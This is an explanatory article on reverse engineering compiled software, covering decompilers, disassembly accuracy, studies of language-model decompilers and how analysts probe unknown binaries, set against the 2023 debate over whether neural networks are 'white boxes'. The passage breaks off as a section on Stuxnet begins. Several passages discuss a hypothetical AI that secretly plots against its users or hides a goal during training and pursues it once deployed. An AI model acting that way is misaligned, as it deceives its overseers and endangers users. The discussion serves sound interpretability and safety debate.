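# Reverse engineering of compiled software and the dispute over AI opacity

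## What is a compiled program, and why does it come up in the dispute over AI opacity?

A compiled program is software translated into a form that a processor can run. Programmers write source code, which is text with names, comments and a visible structure. A compiler translates that text into machine code, a long series of very small instructions encoded as numbers, and stores the result in a file called a binary. For example, the source code of an email filter might contain a rule named "is_junk" that moves a message to the junk folder if it mentions a lottery and the sender is not in the address book. A comment beside the rule might mention that customers had complained of lottery scams. In the binary, the same rule is a series of steps such as copying a number from memory, comparing it with another, and jumping to a different place in the file if they match. The computer can run the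 binary without the source code, and someone who buys the filter usually gets only the binary.

A neural network can do the same job without anyone writing the rule. It is a large formula that turns an input (here the words of a message) into an output (a junk score). The numbers in the formula are called weights. Training sets them automatically by running the network on many example messages and adjusting the weights when the score is wrong. The gradient guides these adjustments by showing how much the output would change if each weight changed a little.

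A junk filter with only two weights could score a message as w₁ × (times "lottery" appears) + w₂ × (times "invoice" appears). An honest message from an accountant contains "invoice" twice and "lottery" never, so the gradient of its score is (0, 2): raising w₂ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and changing w₁ does nothing. If the filter junked that message, training lowers w₂ slightly. Training repeats this step, wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · ∂L/∂wᵢ, where L measures the error on the examples and η is a small step size. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained with the same step, but they have billions of weights in many layers, and hardly any of those weights has a meaning as plain as how suspicious the word "invoice" is.

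The owner of a binary or a list of weights can read and overwrite every number in the file. People who argue about AI risk disagree over how much this access matters, and both sides have used ordinary software to support their case.

### Who reads binaries

Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross gave the usual definition of reverse engineering in a 1990 article in the magazine IEEE Software. They defined it as analysing a system to identify its parts and how they relate, and then representing the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. They treated changing the system as a separate activity. An analyst who has only the email filter's binary starts with its instructions. By this definition, she has finished when she can say which instructions read the address book, which ones search for words, and how the two results combine into a decision.

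Malware analysts reverse engineer compiled programs because virus writers don't release their source code, and a company with infected machines needs to know what the virus copied and where it sent the copies. Vulnerability researchers look for bugs that an attacker could use, often in products whose makers keep the source private. Attackers examine programs in the same way to find bugs they can exploit. Old software may also need reverse engineering. A factory may depend on a control program whose supplier closed years ago and whose source code nobody can find, and somebody has to work out what the program does before anyone can replace it.

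People reverse engineer binaries for a living, so binaries are evidently readable to some degree, but it is slow work for specialists. In the dispute over AI opacity, one side tends to emphasize that binaries can be read, and the other that reading them is slow and takes expertise.

### The exchange of 2023

Engineers call a device a black box if they can observe only what goes in and what comes out, and a white box if they can see the workings. Neural networks have long had a reputation as black boxes. Nora Belrose (2023) disputed this in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which she wrote for a September debate about whether governments should pause AI development. The debate was held on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Belrose was head of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, at the research group EleutherAI.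 She opposed a pause, partly because she thought AI systems were easier to bring into line with human wishes than pessimists suppose.

Belrose compared artificial neural networks with human brains. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. Scanners detect only coarse traces of its activity, such as blood flow, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of its cells. Parents and teachers therefore have to influence children from outside, through example, reward and punishment, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. With an artificial network, Belrose wrote, "we have full read-write access to their internals". She added that networks are a special kind of computer program, and that "we can analyze and manipulate computer programs however we want at essentially no cost".

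Because every weight is available, a developer can compute the gradient for any measure of performance and nudge all the weights in the direction that improves it. Repeating this is called gradient descent, and nobody can do it to a brain. Belrose thought the method almost impossible to trick, since the calculation takes in everything the network computes. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its users, gradient descent would detect the plan and almost surely make it less likely, because such plans do not help a network score well with human raters. The argument that training tends to remove hidden intentions because all the weights are available therefore depends on the claim that networks are white boxes.

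Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on AI modelled on the brain, objected to the word "analyze" the same day in the comments under Belrose's essay. He asked readers to imagine walking past a dumpster that holds a suitcase with millions of dollars in it. In one sense you can take the money at essentially no cost, but you don't, because you don't know it is there, and all the value is in knowing. To Byrnes, a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and the people who try to work out what such models are doing spend months on a single project.

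Belrose answered that she had meant that running a gradient-based optimiser takes little effort, and she considered that enough for good-enough alignment. Her own interpretability research was "icing on the cake". She conceded that it took some effort, but far less than opening a skull. Byrnes said he had no quarrel with someone who called a network a black box with one extra output, the gradient. He did object to the sentence about analysing programs however we want. As a test, he proposed offering a random software engineer a one-terabyte compiled executable, to take home and do anything with, and asking whether it is closer to a white box or a black box. Byrnes predicted that most would say black, even though they could look at all the bits, step through the program as it ran and use a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into something resembling source code. He thought most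 would also say no if asked whether they could analyse it with essentially no effort.

This is a guess about what engineers would say. Byrnes ran no survey, and a survey would in any case have measured how engineers use a phrase. As an illustration it is well chosen all the same, because it grants everything Belrose had claimed about read-write access and leaves the reader doubting that access settles the matter. (Her reply was that a network, unlike a binary, comes with gradients that make it easy to change.)

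In the same thread, Rafael Harth thought a model was "literally" transparent because everything in it is visible and the only difficulty is working out what it means, though he granted that this difficulty looked large enough to cancel the benefit. Chris Leong worried that the white-box label would make people talk past each other. Belrose replied that "black box" was itself confusing and that she was trying to displace it.

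She repeated the claim later that year in "AI is easy to control", an essay written with Quintin Pope. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* describes Pope as a doctoral student in computer science who puts the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1 percent, and the joint essay gives about the same figure for human extinction through AI. On 1 December, Byrnes (2023) pointed out in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that different fields use "white box" and "black box" differently. He asked everyone to stop using both terms and offered two plain statements that he hoped all sides could accept.

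One point made in the dispute was that a developer can view any of a language model's billions of weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse brain. Another was that a model's behavior can be much harder to explain than a conventional program's. If a model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it didn't output "banana" might take decades of work. When the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, reliably does something odd, the people who work on its source code can generally explain why, often within minutes.

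The software in that last example differs from the software in September's. The kernel's developers have its source code, and many of them wrote it, while the owner of the terabyte executable has no source code and did not write the program. Byrnes's two views are consistent, but one needs evidence about how well people understand programs they wrote, and the other needs evidence about how well they understand programs they were given. Not everyone agreed even with the statement about apples and bananas. Kaj Sotala, commenting under Byrnes's post, expected researchers to have a fairly rigorous theory and toolkit for such questions in less than a decade, provided that the design of language models does not keep changing.

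Another critic of the joint essay, in a quick reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw a "huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding what is going on inside it. The critic wrote that having the weights was reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermined that hope. Pope objected that the white-box claim had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He said it meant that one can control a system much better by optimising its insides than by working on it from outside, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works.

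### Access, understanding, changeability

By this stage, people were using "white box" to mean at least three different things: access, understanding and changeability. Access means being able to see and edit every part of a program or network. The owner of the email filter has it as soon as the file is on her disk. Understanding means being able to predict what the program or network will do on inputs nobody has tried, and to say which parts cause that behaviour. She has it if she can say in advance what will happen to a message in Portuguese from an unknown sender, and why. Changeability means being able to alter the behaviour in a wanted direction, with or without understanding it. She has it if she can stop the filter from sending her accountant's messages to junk, even if all she did was retrain it on fifty of them.

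Access alone guarantees neither understanding nor the ability to make changes, and either of those can exist without the other. Byrnes gave two examples in the September thread under Belrose's essay. A box with many knobs on the outside may be easy to adjust and still be a black box. An old thermostat with a bimetallic strip and a broken dial cannot be adjusted, yet anyone can understand it after thirty seconds of explanation. Chikofsky and Cross had made much the same distinction when they separated examination from change.

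Once access, changeability and understanding are separated, the two camps disagree about less than it first seemed. Nobody in the exchange denies that we have access to a network's internals. Sam Marks, who has substantial worries about the optimists' case, listed this access in the comments under Byrnes's post as a real advantage that networks have over people. Belrose and Pope care chiefly about being able to change a network, and Byrnes objects to calling that understanding. They still disagree, partly on factual grounds, about how much work it takes to get from access to understanding, and whether being able to change a network is good enough when we don't understand it.

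How much of a compiled program an analyst must understand depends on what she wants to know. She may have a specific question about one behaviour, such as whether a mail filter sends copies of messages to anybody. She can look for the instructions that open a network connection, or run the filter on a test machine and watch the traffic, and she may get her answer without understanding most of the file. At other times, she wants to establish that no message, however oddly worded, will make the filter forward the mailbox to a stranger. A single message could disprove this, but testing can't establish it because there are too many possible messages to try. Those of exactly 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, already number 27¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁴³. She needs an argument about how the filter works that also covers the untested messages.

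Worries about advanced AI are often of this second kind. In the same comments, Marks gave an example when he said he did not trust current knowledge of how networks generalise enough to rule out a model that behaves well during training and testing but pursues a hidden goal once in use. Belrose's argument about secret plots bears on the same worry, but she claimed only that training makes a plot less likely, which is weaker than showing that no input would trigger one.

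Programmers have several decades of experience with these questions. Belrose's original sentence would be supported if analysts who start with only a binary regularly came to understand it with modest effort, and if that effort did not rise steeply as programs grew. Her fallback position, that changeability is enough, would be supported by cases where people safely alter and rely on programs that nobody has read in full. Byrnes's position would be supported if the effort of reading did rise steeply with size, or if a determined author could make a program unreadable even with every byte visible. Old bugs in public source code look like the best evidence for him, because readers of that code even had the names and comments. They would be weaker evidence if it turned out that hardly anyone had looked.

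The record of reverse engineering could also be mixed. If analysts can usually answer specific questions about a program but usually can't confirm that it lacks something, each side would be right about the kind of question it had in mind. How far the record applies to AI depends on how closely a trained network resembles a binary. Chris Olah, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability (research that tries to reverse engineer networks from their weights and internal activity), has compared a network's weights to a binary. Unlike those weights, though, a binary starts out as source code that somebody wrote.

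## What does compilation throw away, and what can a decompiler recover?

A compiler preserves what the processor needs in order to run a program and drops most of what programmers write for one another. As an illustration, here is the junk rule from the email filter in C, a language common in system software:

```c
static int in_book(const struct book *b, const char *who)
{
    for (int i = 0; i < b->count; i++)
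        if (strcmp(b->entry[i], who) == 0)
            return 1;
    return 0;
}

/* Customers complained about lottery scams. */
int is_junk(const struct message *m, const struct book *b)
{
    if (strstr(m->body, "lottery") == NULL)
        return 0;
    return !in_book(b, m->sender);
}
```

The function `is_junk` searches the body of a message for the word "lottery" and returns 0 (not junk) if the word is absent. If the word is present, it calls a helper, `in_book`, which compares the sender with each entry in the address book. The standard library functions `strstr` and `strcmp` search and compare text. The programmer has defined two data structures elsewhere. A message has a sender, a subject and a body, and an address book has a count and a list of entries.

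An optimising compiler could turn both functions into the following instructions, with labels here in place of addresses:

```
        push  r12
        push  rbp
        push  rbx
        mov   rbp, rdi
        mov   r12, rsi
        mov   rdi, [rdi+16]
        mov   esi, 0x4a2010
        call  strstr
        test  rax, rax
        je    zero
        xor   ebx, ebx
next:   cmp   ebx, [r12]
        jge   one
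        mov   rax, [r12+8]
        mov   rdi, [rax+rbx*8]
        mov   rsi, [rbp]
        call  strcmp
        add   ebx, 1
        test  eax, eax
        jne   next
zero:   xor   eax, eax
        jmp   done
one:    mov   eax, 1
done:   pop   rbx
        pop   rbp
        pop   r12
        ret
```

Names such as `rbx` and `r12` refer to registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. Square brackets mean the contents of memory at an address, and 0x4a2010 is the address where the file stores the word "lottery".

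The names `is_junk`, `body` and `sender` are gone, and so is the comment about the customers. The data structures have become distances in bytes, so the body is now whatever lies 16 bytes into the message. These instructions don't show that the subject lies 8 bytes in, because the rule never uses it. The `for` loop has become a comparison and some jumps. The helper `in_book` no longer exists as a function, because the compiler has copied its contents into `is_junk` (called inlining) and left no boundary between the two.

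Compilation preserves the program's behaviour exactly, including its mistakes. `strstr` is case-sensitive, so a message about a "LOTTERY" gets past this filter, and this is as clear from the assembly as from the source code. Constants and the text the program searches for also survive. The names of library functions survive if the program loads those functions from a shared library, because the system looks them up by name. Requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection, keep a fixed form that the operating system can recognise.

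So the binary still contains everything needed to predict what the filter will do, but much less information about what the author meant. An analyst has to supply that intent herself.

### From bytes back to C

Programmers built the first decompilers in the 1960s to move software between different kinds of computer, according to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026). Cristina Cifuentes set out a general design in her 1994 doctoral thesis. The Hex-Rays decompiler, which works with the disassembler IDA Pro, made C-like output the norm from 2007, and the US National Security Agency made its tool Ghidra open source in 2019. Most decompilers still go through much the same stages.

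A decompiler begins by decoding bytes into instructions. On the x86 processors found in many PCs, an instruction takes between 1 and 15 bytes, and no marker separates it from the next. The instruction `mov eax, 1` near the end of the listing consists of the bytes b8 01 00 00 00. A disassembler that starts one byte late reads 01 00 and then 00 00, both valid instructions that add a number to a value in memory.

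Reverse-engineering tools also have to tell code apart from data. The letters of "lottery", for example, form four valid x86 instructions: one reads from a device, one writes to a device, and two are conditional jumps. Tools avoid mistaking such data for code by following jumps and calls from a known starting point and treating whatever they reach as code. This fails where the program computes a jump's target while it runs. No method can resolve every such jump in every program, so tools also use rules of thumb, such as how functions usually begin.

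To find functions, the tool collects the addresses that other code calls and looks for typical openings, such as the three `push` instructions above. This locates `is_junk` but can't recover `in_book`. Many tools then translate the instructions into an internal language that is the same for every processor.

Next, the tool builds a control-flow graph. It splits the function into blocks, which are stretches of instructions that run from start to finish without a jump, and links each block to those that can follow it. The graph of `is_junk` has seven blocks and one backward link, from the comparison of senders to the test of the counter.

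Then the tool traces data through the graph. The caller passes the address of the message in `rdi` and the function copies it to `rbp`, so the later read from `[rbp]` must fetch the first item in the message. Tracing also helps with types. `strstr` accepts only addresses of text, so there must be an address of text 16 bytes into the message. The jump `jge` shows that the count is signed, meaning that it can be negative, because the compiler would have used `jae` for an unsigned number.

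Finally, the tool rebuilds loops and conditions. The backward link means there is a loop, but `for`, `while` and `do` can all produce the same graph, so the tool has to pick one. Typical output, again as an illustration, looks like this:

```c
undefined4 FUN_00401a30(undefined8 *param_1, int *param_2)
{
  char *pcVar1;
  int iVar2;
  long lVar3;

  pcVar1 = strstr((char *)param_1[2], "lottery");
  if (pcVar1 != (char *)0x0) {
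    lVar3 = 0;
    do {
      if (*param_2 <= (int)lVar3) {
        return 1;
      }
      iVar2 = strcmp(*(char **)(*(long *)(param_2 + 2) + lVar3 * 8),
                     (char *)*param_1);
      lVar3 = lVar3 + 1;
    } while (iVar2 != 0);
  }
  return 0;
}
```

The function's new name is its address. `undefined4` is a placeholder for four bytes of unknown type, and `param_1[2]` is the body of the message. The output is ugly, but it computes the same thing as the original. An experienced reader could probably work out the rule in a few minutes.

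Debugging information helps a decompiler recover some of what compilation throws away. A compiler can leave this information in the file, and a software company can strip it out before release. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three language models score decompiler output on a ten-point scale. With debugging information, IDA's score for types rose by 1.69 points and its score for structure by only 0.17. That makes sense, because the structure comes from the jumps, which are in the binary either way.

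Names are different, because a stripped binary contains only hints about them. Shimane and colleagues counted 42 studies of name recovery, 31 of which used machine learning, compared with one of 29 on rebuilding loops and conditions. A trained model might well suggest `is_spam` for this function, which would be a good guess about the author's purpose.

### How reliable is the assembly?

Disassembly is unsolved in the general case, but it works much better on ordinary software. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Disassembly on Full-Scale x86/x64 Binaries*, Andriesse, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran nine disassemblers on 981 real programs produced by normal compilers. They concluded that earlier research had focused on isolated corner cases, making reviewers too pessimistic. Data in the middle of code and overlapping instructions were rarer in practice than the literature suggested. *On the Generation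 of Disassembly Ground Truth and the Evaluation of Disassemblers* (2020) reported that many disassemblers were by then highly accurate on real binaries.

A demanding test of a disassembler is to rebuild the program from its output. *Datalog Disassembly* describes Ddisasm, a tool that turns a stripped binary into assembly code that can be reassembled, and reports tests on thousands of programs. Confusing an address with an ordinary number can break the rebuilt program, even if the disassembled code looks right.

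These results have not settled the subject. Shimane and colleagues found 62 studies on recovering instructions and function boundaries, and Pang and colleagues' *SoK* (2020), short for "systematization of knowledge", is devoted to reviewing x86 disassembly. The good results also concern code that was not deliberately obfuscated, and obfuscation can bring the difficult cases back. But for an ordinary program, Byrnes's imagined engineer could expect mostly trustworthy assembly. Her difficulty would be working out what a terabyte of it was for.

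### Many sources, one binary

Let C(s) be the binary that a particular compiler, with particular settings, makes from source code s. Deleting the comment about lottery scams or renaming `in_book` leaves C(s) unchanged, and rewriting the `for` loop in `in_book` as a `while` loop usually does too. Many different sources therefore compile to the same binary b. A decompiler D receives only b, which doesn't contain the original text, so no decompiler can guarantee that D(C(s)) = s.

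A decompiler can aim for an equivalent source instead, one that compiles to a program with the same behaviour:

run(C(D(b)), x) = run(b, x) for every input x.

Researchers check in several ways whether recovered source behaves like the original program. The weakest check is whether the source compiles, which shows little about what it does. A better one is to run the recompiled program and the original on the same inputs and compare the results, but that covers only the inputs tried. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree on all inputs, a limit related to Rice's theorem.

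Comparing the programs byte for byte avoids the problem in some cases. If compiling the recovered source with the original compiler and settings yields the same machine code, the recovered program behaves like the original on every input. A mismatch proves very little, though, because a compiler that used `r13` instead of `r12` for the address book would produce different bytes for a filter that behaves identically. The test also requires the right compiler and settings, which researchers know if they compiled the samples themselves, but which someone with an unknown virus may have to guess.

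### How much do decompilers get right?

People long judged decompilers mainly by whether the output was readable. In 2020, Liu and Wang tested correctness with DecFuzzer, a tool that recompiled the decompiled versions of randomly generated C programs and compared how they ran with how the originals ran. Shimane and colleagues found that 89 of 116 studies of machine-learning methods scored the output by comparing items in it, such as names or types, with a reference, while far fewer ran the code.

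Liu, Huang and colleagues ran the decompiled code. They wrote 240 small test functions, grouped them into eight source files, and compiled each file in 80 ways to get 640 binaries, which they put through five conventional decompilers. Because raw decompiler output seldom compiles, they had a language model edit it in response to compiler errors, for up to 50 rounds. Averaged over three repair models, about 65 percent of the output from each of IDA and Ghidra became a complete program.

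Very few of those programs did exactly what the original did. With one repair model, 24 of 1,945 rebuilt programs from all five decompilers printed the same output as the original, and IDA accounted for 15 of the 24. This was a strict test, because each program bundled about 30 functions on average and one wrong value anywhere could spoil the match. Of the individual function calls that could be compared, 78.5 percent had the same inputs and outputs as in the original. The repair model may also have introduced some of the errors. Still, decompiling a program and repairing the result would usually not have produced a usable replacement.

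Single functions are an easier target. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods that use language models to recover source code. It compiled 500 C functions from ExeBench, a public collection, for nine processor types at five optimisation levels, with and without names. This gave 45,000 samples, though they are 90 versions each of the same 500 functions. The best method, Agent4Decompile, takes Ghidra's output and repeatedly corrects it in response to compiler errors and failed tests. Its code compiled and had the right interface for 64 percent of samples, passed the behavioural tests for 58 percent, and matched byte for byte for 22 percent. The next-best method passed the behavioural tests for only 35 percent.

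The language models depended heavily on conventional decompilers. Methods that started from a decompiler's output passed on 36 percent of samples on average, while the three that started from assembly passed on between 3 and 7 percent. Stripping the names hardly affected the top methods' pass rates, which fits the idea that names matter to readers and not to the processor. Pass rates fell steadily as compiler optimisation rearranged the code more aggressively.

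Liu, Huang and colleagues found the reverse for their rebuilt programs, which preserved the most behaviour at the highest of the standard optimisation levels. I would not rely on that result, because their paper gives the rate at that level as 24.8 percent in one place and 16.0 percent in another.

Kohli and colleagues' figures could be too high or too low. ExeBench is older than the models, so some of its functions may have been in their training data. But the general-purpose models in the study were fairly small. In a side experiment, moving from a model with 12 billion weights to one with 31 billion raised the pass rate by 37 percent in relative terms, so the largest commercial models might well do better. C is also the favourable case. On 50 functions in each of several languages, with one round of compiler feedback, the team recovered working C from C binaries 59 percent of the time.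 The rate was 12 percent for C++ and 1 percent for Rust, mostly because the recovered functions compiled but had the wrong interface.

### Readable and wrong

Decompiled code that is easier to read isn't always more accurate. Liu, Huang and colleagues give the example of a function that checks five signed numbers in order and reports the first that isn't positive. The decompiler angr produced a chain of conditions that was easier to follow than the original, but it declared the numbers as unsigned, so a value of −1 counts as 4,294,967,295 and passes as positive. Ghidra's version contained the strange expression `(0 < e) + 4` but gave the right answer every time.

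Language models write code that can look right even when it is wrong, which makes decompilation errors harder to notice. *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that produced a clean function for filling a list with numbers. The function compiled, but for the input 3 it returned 3, 7, 9 where the original returned 3, 5, 7. Running one test exposed the mistake, and the model corrected it, but errors that the tests miss are harder to catch.

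*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) gives an example of decompiled code that passes its tests but behaves differently from the original. The ExeBench function `decode6` converts a position in a sequence into coordinates in a grid of six-column bands, where the last band may be narrower. None of its ten tests reaches the last band. The language-model decompiler SK2Decompile merged the standard width and the current band's width into one variable. Its version passed all ten tests but agreed with the original on only 70 of 100 new inputs.

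To measure this more widely, they collected functions from real software libraries on GitHub and were able to test 291 of them. For each function, a fuzzer (a tool that keeps varying inputs to reach new parts of a program) used the original to build a set of inputs. They then ran the original and recompiled versions on every input and compared return values, changes to memory, crashes and hangs. In the results below, the second column counts functions whose two versions matched on every input.

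| Decompiler | Compiles | Agrees on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| Ghidra, rewritten by LLM4Decompile | 90% | 62% |
| Ghidra, edited by DeGPT-Qwen | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% |
| Hex-Rays, rewritten by GLM-5.2 | 80% | 71% |
| Hex-Rays, rewritten by SK2Decompile | 41% | 32% |

Nearly all of Ghidra's output that compiled was also correct on these inputs. More functions compiled with LLM4Decompile, but fewer were correct, so ranking the two tools by how often their output compiles would favor the less accurate one.

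The same group found that published tests catch most errors but not all. Across three collections with their own tests, 4.9 percent of the outputs that passed every test still behaved differently on other inputs. For language-model systems on ExeBench, the rate ranged from 2 to 10 percent. Kohli and colleagues' 58 percent is therefore probably a little too high, although they generated their own tests, so the correction may not carry over exactly.

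Much of the trouble seems to come from language models filling gaps. When Ghidra prints `undefined4`, a reader can see that the type is unknown. A language model tends to replace the placeholder with a definite type, or with a field or function name found neither in Ghidra's output nor in the original source. On the GitHub functions, output that compiled was wrong 53 percent of the time when it contained at least one such addition, against 20 percent when it contained none. Liu, Raff and Micinski acknowledge that harder functions may lead to both more additions and more errors, so the additions may not be the cause. DeGPT-Qwen, which edits lightly and removed only 16 percent of the placeholders, stayed much closer to Ghidra's results.

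The most worrying result for security work comes from a test of 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, each paired with an input that crashed the original. In 25 cases (8.7 percent), LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed. This never happened with Ghidra's output, though only 30 percent of it compiled, compared with 64 percent of LLM4Decompile's. An analyst who tested only LLM4Decompile's code would have wrongly reported that the binary was free of those 25 vulnerabilities. Analysts can guard against this by using the readable version to decide where to look, then checking the important lines against the assembly, where the difference may be a single `jge` instruction.

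## How do analysts find out what an unknown program does?

A decompiler may turn a large binary into tens of thousands of functions with names like `FUN_00401a30`. An analyst with a specific question, such as whether an email filter sends copies of messages to anyone, needs only a few of these functions, and much of her work is finding them.

Only a handful of studies have looked at how people do this. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) observed 16 experienced reverse engineers. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. Each retraced recent work on a program, usually while sharing a screen. The original work had taken from several hours to weeks. The interviewer asked to see false starts too, but people who retrace a solved problem probably make the process look more direct than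 it was.

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who studies the insides of neural networks, shares notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. The programs Yona described usually range from a few megabytes to hundreds of megabytes, and he thought trying to reverse engineer one completely was a waste of time.

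### The first look

Fifteen of the 16 participants listed the text stored in the binary and the functions it imports from the operating system or from shared libraries. Ordinary tools can do this in seconds. In the email filter, an unfamiliar web address or the network functions `connect` and `send` would give the analyst somewhere to start. If she found neither, she still couldn't conclude that the filter never goes online, because a program can also look up functions by name while it runs. One participant who saw malware use `GetProcAddress`, the Windows function that does this lookup, suspected that the malware was hiding which functions it called.

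Some participants also checked the file's metadata, its built-in protections, and the images and other files it loads. One checked the protections early because he had gone on long detours when he didn't. Malware authors often compress or encrypt their code, so the text and imports make no sense until the program unpacks itself. Two participants said they had to undo this before they could begin.

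Seven participants ran the program early on to see what it did. Malware analysts do this on an isolated machine, where a virus can't reach other computers. If the email filter sent a message to an unknown server during such a run, its owner would have her answer at once. If it sent nothing, that would be weaker evidence, since the filter might send copies only at night, or only of messages that mention invoices.

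By this stage the analyst normally has a guess. According to Yona, experts start with strong expectations about how such a program would work and look for the few pieces of evidence that would distinguish between their guesses. The analyst might suppose that the filter uploads the messages it can't classify so that its maker can improve it. If so, there should be a network call somewhere near the code that computes the junk score.

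### Finding the relevant code

Analysts can often use something visible on the screen to find the code behind it. One participant in the study ran a program whose free version displayed a pop-up about limited features. He saw nowhere to enter a licence code, so he inferred that the program checked the licence online. He then searched the disassembly for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the licence check nearby.

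Yona described a similar method for Photoshop, which displays a pop-up when someone enters a wrong serial number. The analyst sets a breakpoint, a marker at which the program pauses, on every call to `MessageBoxA`, the Windows function that displays pop-ups. She enters a wrong number and notes where the program stops. She then uses the call stack, a list of the functions that are waiting for another to finish, to find the code that rejected the number.

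Analysts also recognise code by its patterns. A malware analyst in the study noticed the addresses of well-known websites, followed by calls that connected to them and a check for a non-zero result. He had seen the same pattern before, so he concluded that the malware was testing whether the infected computer was online. Seven participants said they search the web for unusual constants. MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, always starts from the same published numbers, so finding them is usually enough to identify it.

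Yona's example was floating-point multiplication, which is arithmetic on numbers that can have fractional parts. Large blocks of it are rare in most software but common in code that decompresses images. If the functions that read image files call such a block, it is very likely the decompressor, although the call alone would be weak evidence. (Nanda's notes contrast this with neural networks, where it takes a lot of work just to find out how the network represents things.)

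Analysts also rely on expectations about programmers. Yona thinks in C rather than assembly, and asks how the programmer would have approached the task. One participant in the study worked mostly in the Hex-Rays decompiler, although he knew it made mistakes. If it showed him an infinite loop where none made sense, he blamed the decompiler, because in programming "no one does anything all that odd". That assumption is reasonable for most commercial software but risky when the author wants to mislead.

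When nothing looked familiar, participants relied on simple rules. One went to the largest functions, provided she could tell them apart from library code. Another avoided any function with a hundred references to it, because it was probably just an error check. Fourteen participants renamed variables as they went, and 14 took notes. A malware analyst changed a function's name from an address to "read file", which made every function that called it easier to read. *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020), an interview study, found that experienced engineers struggled to manage their hypotheses and organise their results.

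### Reading closely and testing the guess

Even after finding the right place, analysts read little code line by line. None of the participants Votipka and colleagues observed read more than 50 lines this way. Nine read some code line by line, typically because the passage was short or the program was hard to run. This kind of reading can be slow. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, people took 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about pieces of decompiled malware shorter than 150 lines.

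Sometimes a familiar detail lets the analyst stop early. One participant was reading a function from a card game when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51 and set something called "hold" to values from 0 to 4. He recognised a deck of cards and a poker hand, decided he knew enough, and went back to the code that had called the function.

An analyst who reads the code closely can make a more precise guess and then test it. Thirteen participants tested theirs by running the program under chosen conditions, and 12 used a debugger, which pauses a program at any instruction and lets the user inspect or change its memory. One had worked out that a program would reach some vulnerable-looking code only if it was given two input files with specific text in the first line. She supplied the files and followed the program in the debugger to see what its memory held when it reached that code. Another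 was studying malware that checked for a debugger, so he changed the check to always report that there wasn't one.

A third participant thought that some malware used Blowfish, a published encryption method. He wanted to learn whether the malware's author had modified the method, so he downloaded a public version, ran both programs on a file of zeros and compared the results. A match would be strong evidence that the author hadn't, because almost any change to the method would scramble the zeros differently. It wouldn't rule out a special case that only some other file triggers.

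The owner of the email filter could pause it at each call to `send` and look at the data it was about to transmit. If she saw the text of a message, her guess would be right. If the data was a request for an updated list of known scams, her guess would be wrong, but she would return to the surrounding code with a better idea of what it was for.

### What experts skip

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) measured how people with different levels of skill move through a binary. They had 72 people solve two puzzles on a website that showed the assembly code one block at a time and blurred the rest. In each puzzle, participants had to find the condition under which a program would print "Success!!". One program was a small server that printed the message when a third client connected. The other printed it when given a sorted list of at least four numbers. The programs were compiled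 from 146 and 207 lines of source code, with the names stripped, and the website offered neither a decompiler nor a debugger.

The 33 experts took 92 minutes on average to solve both puzzles, and the 39 novices took 340. But this gap is partly due to how the researchers defined experts. They counted everyone who finished in under 172 minutes as an expert, a cutoff based on the approximate time of the slowest person who claimed to reverse engineer binaries often. It is safer to read the results as a comparison of fast and slow solvers.

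The fast solvers looked at less code. Of the 155 blocks in the two programs, 94 mattered to the solutions. The median expert never opened 24 of the blocks, while the median novice skipped only 6. Experts dismissed about 22 percent of the blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, compared with 7 percent for novices. Novices also returned to blocks more often, making 4,326 visits on average, while experts made 1,368. The five fastest people solved the list puzzle after seeing only 60 to 80 percent of its program.

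Yona had similarly said that beginners follow every variable through memory, while experts ask what a piece of code is for and look closely only if it matters. Some other measurements fit his description less well. In the list puzzle, both groups spent about 8 percent of their time on irrelevant functions. Solving times also showed no statistically significant difference between people who worked forward from the start of the program and those who worked backward from the success message. However, some novices and no experts read the functions one after another regardless of their role.

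Most of the experts didn't survey the program before examining the details. Only 36 percent of them had seen 70 percent of the blocks by the time they were 30 percent of the way through, compared with 69 percent of novices. This looks inconsistent with the earlier study, where participants generally wanted an overview first. The difference is probably due to program size, because 200 lines of code are easy to follow without an overview. Mantovani and colleagues expect surveys to be more common with larger programs.

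A block's length was a poor guide to its difficulty. The researchers found 20 blocks that slowed several novices but not the experts, and half were only three instructions long. Many contained an unusual instruction or required the reader to picture how the program had arranged its data in memory.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In June 2010, according to David Kushner's *The Lessons of Stuxnet*, a client of the Belarusian security firm VirusBlokAda wanted to know why its computers kept rebooting. VirusBlokAda reported the worm on 17 June, according to the timeline in Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier*. Symantec, an American antivirus company, published the first version of the dossier on 30 September. The dossier lists Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien as authors and credits many colleagues with three months of work. In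 Germany, the control-system specialist Ralph Langner studied the worm with his colleagues Ralf Rosen and Andreas Timm.

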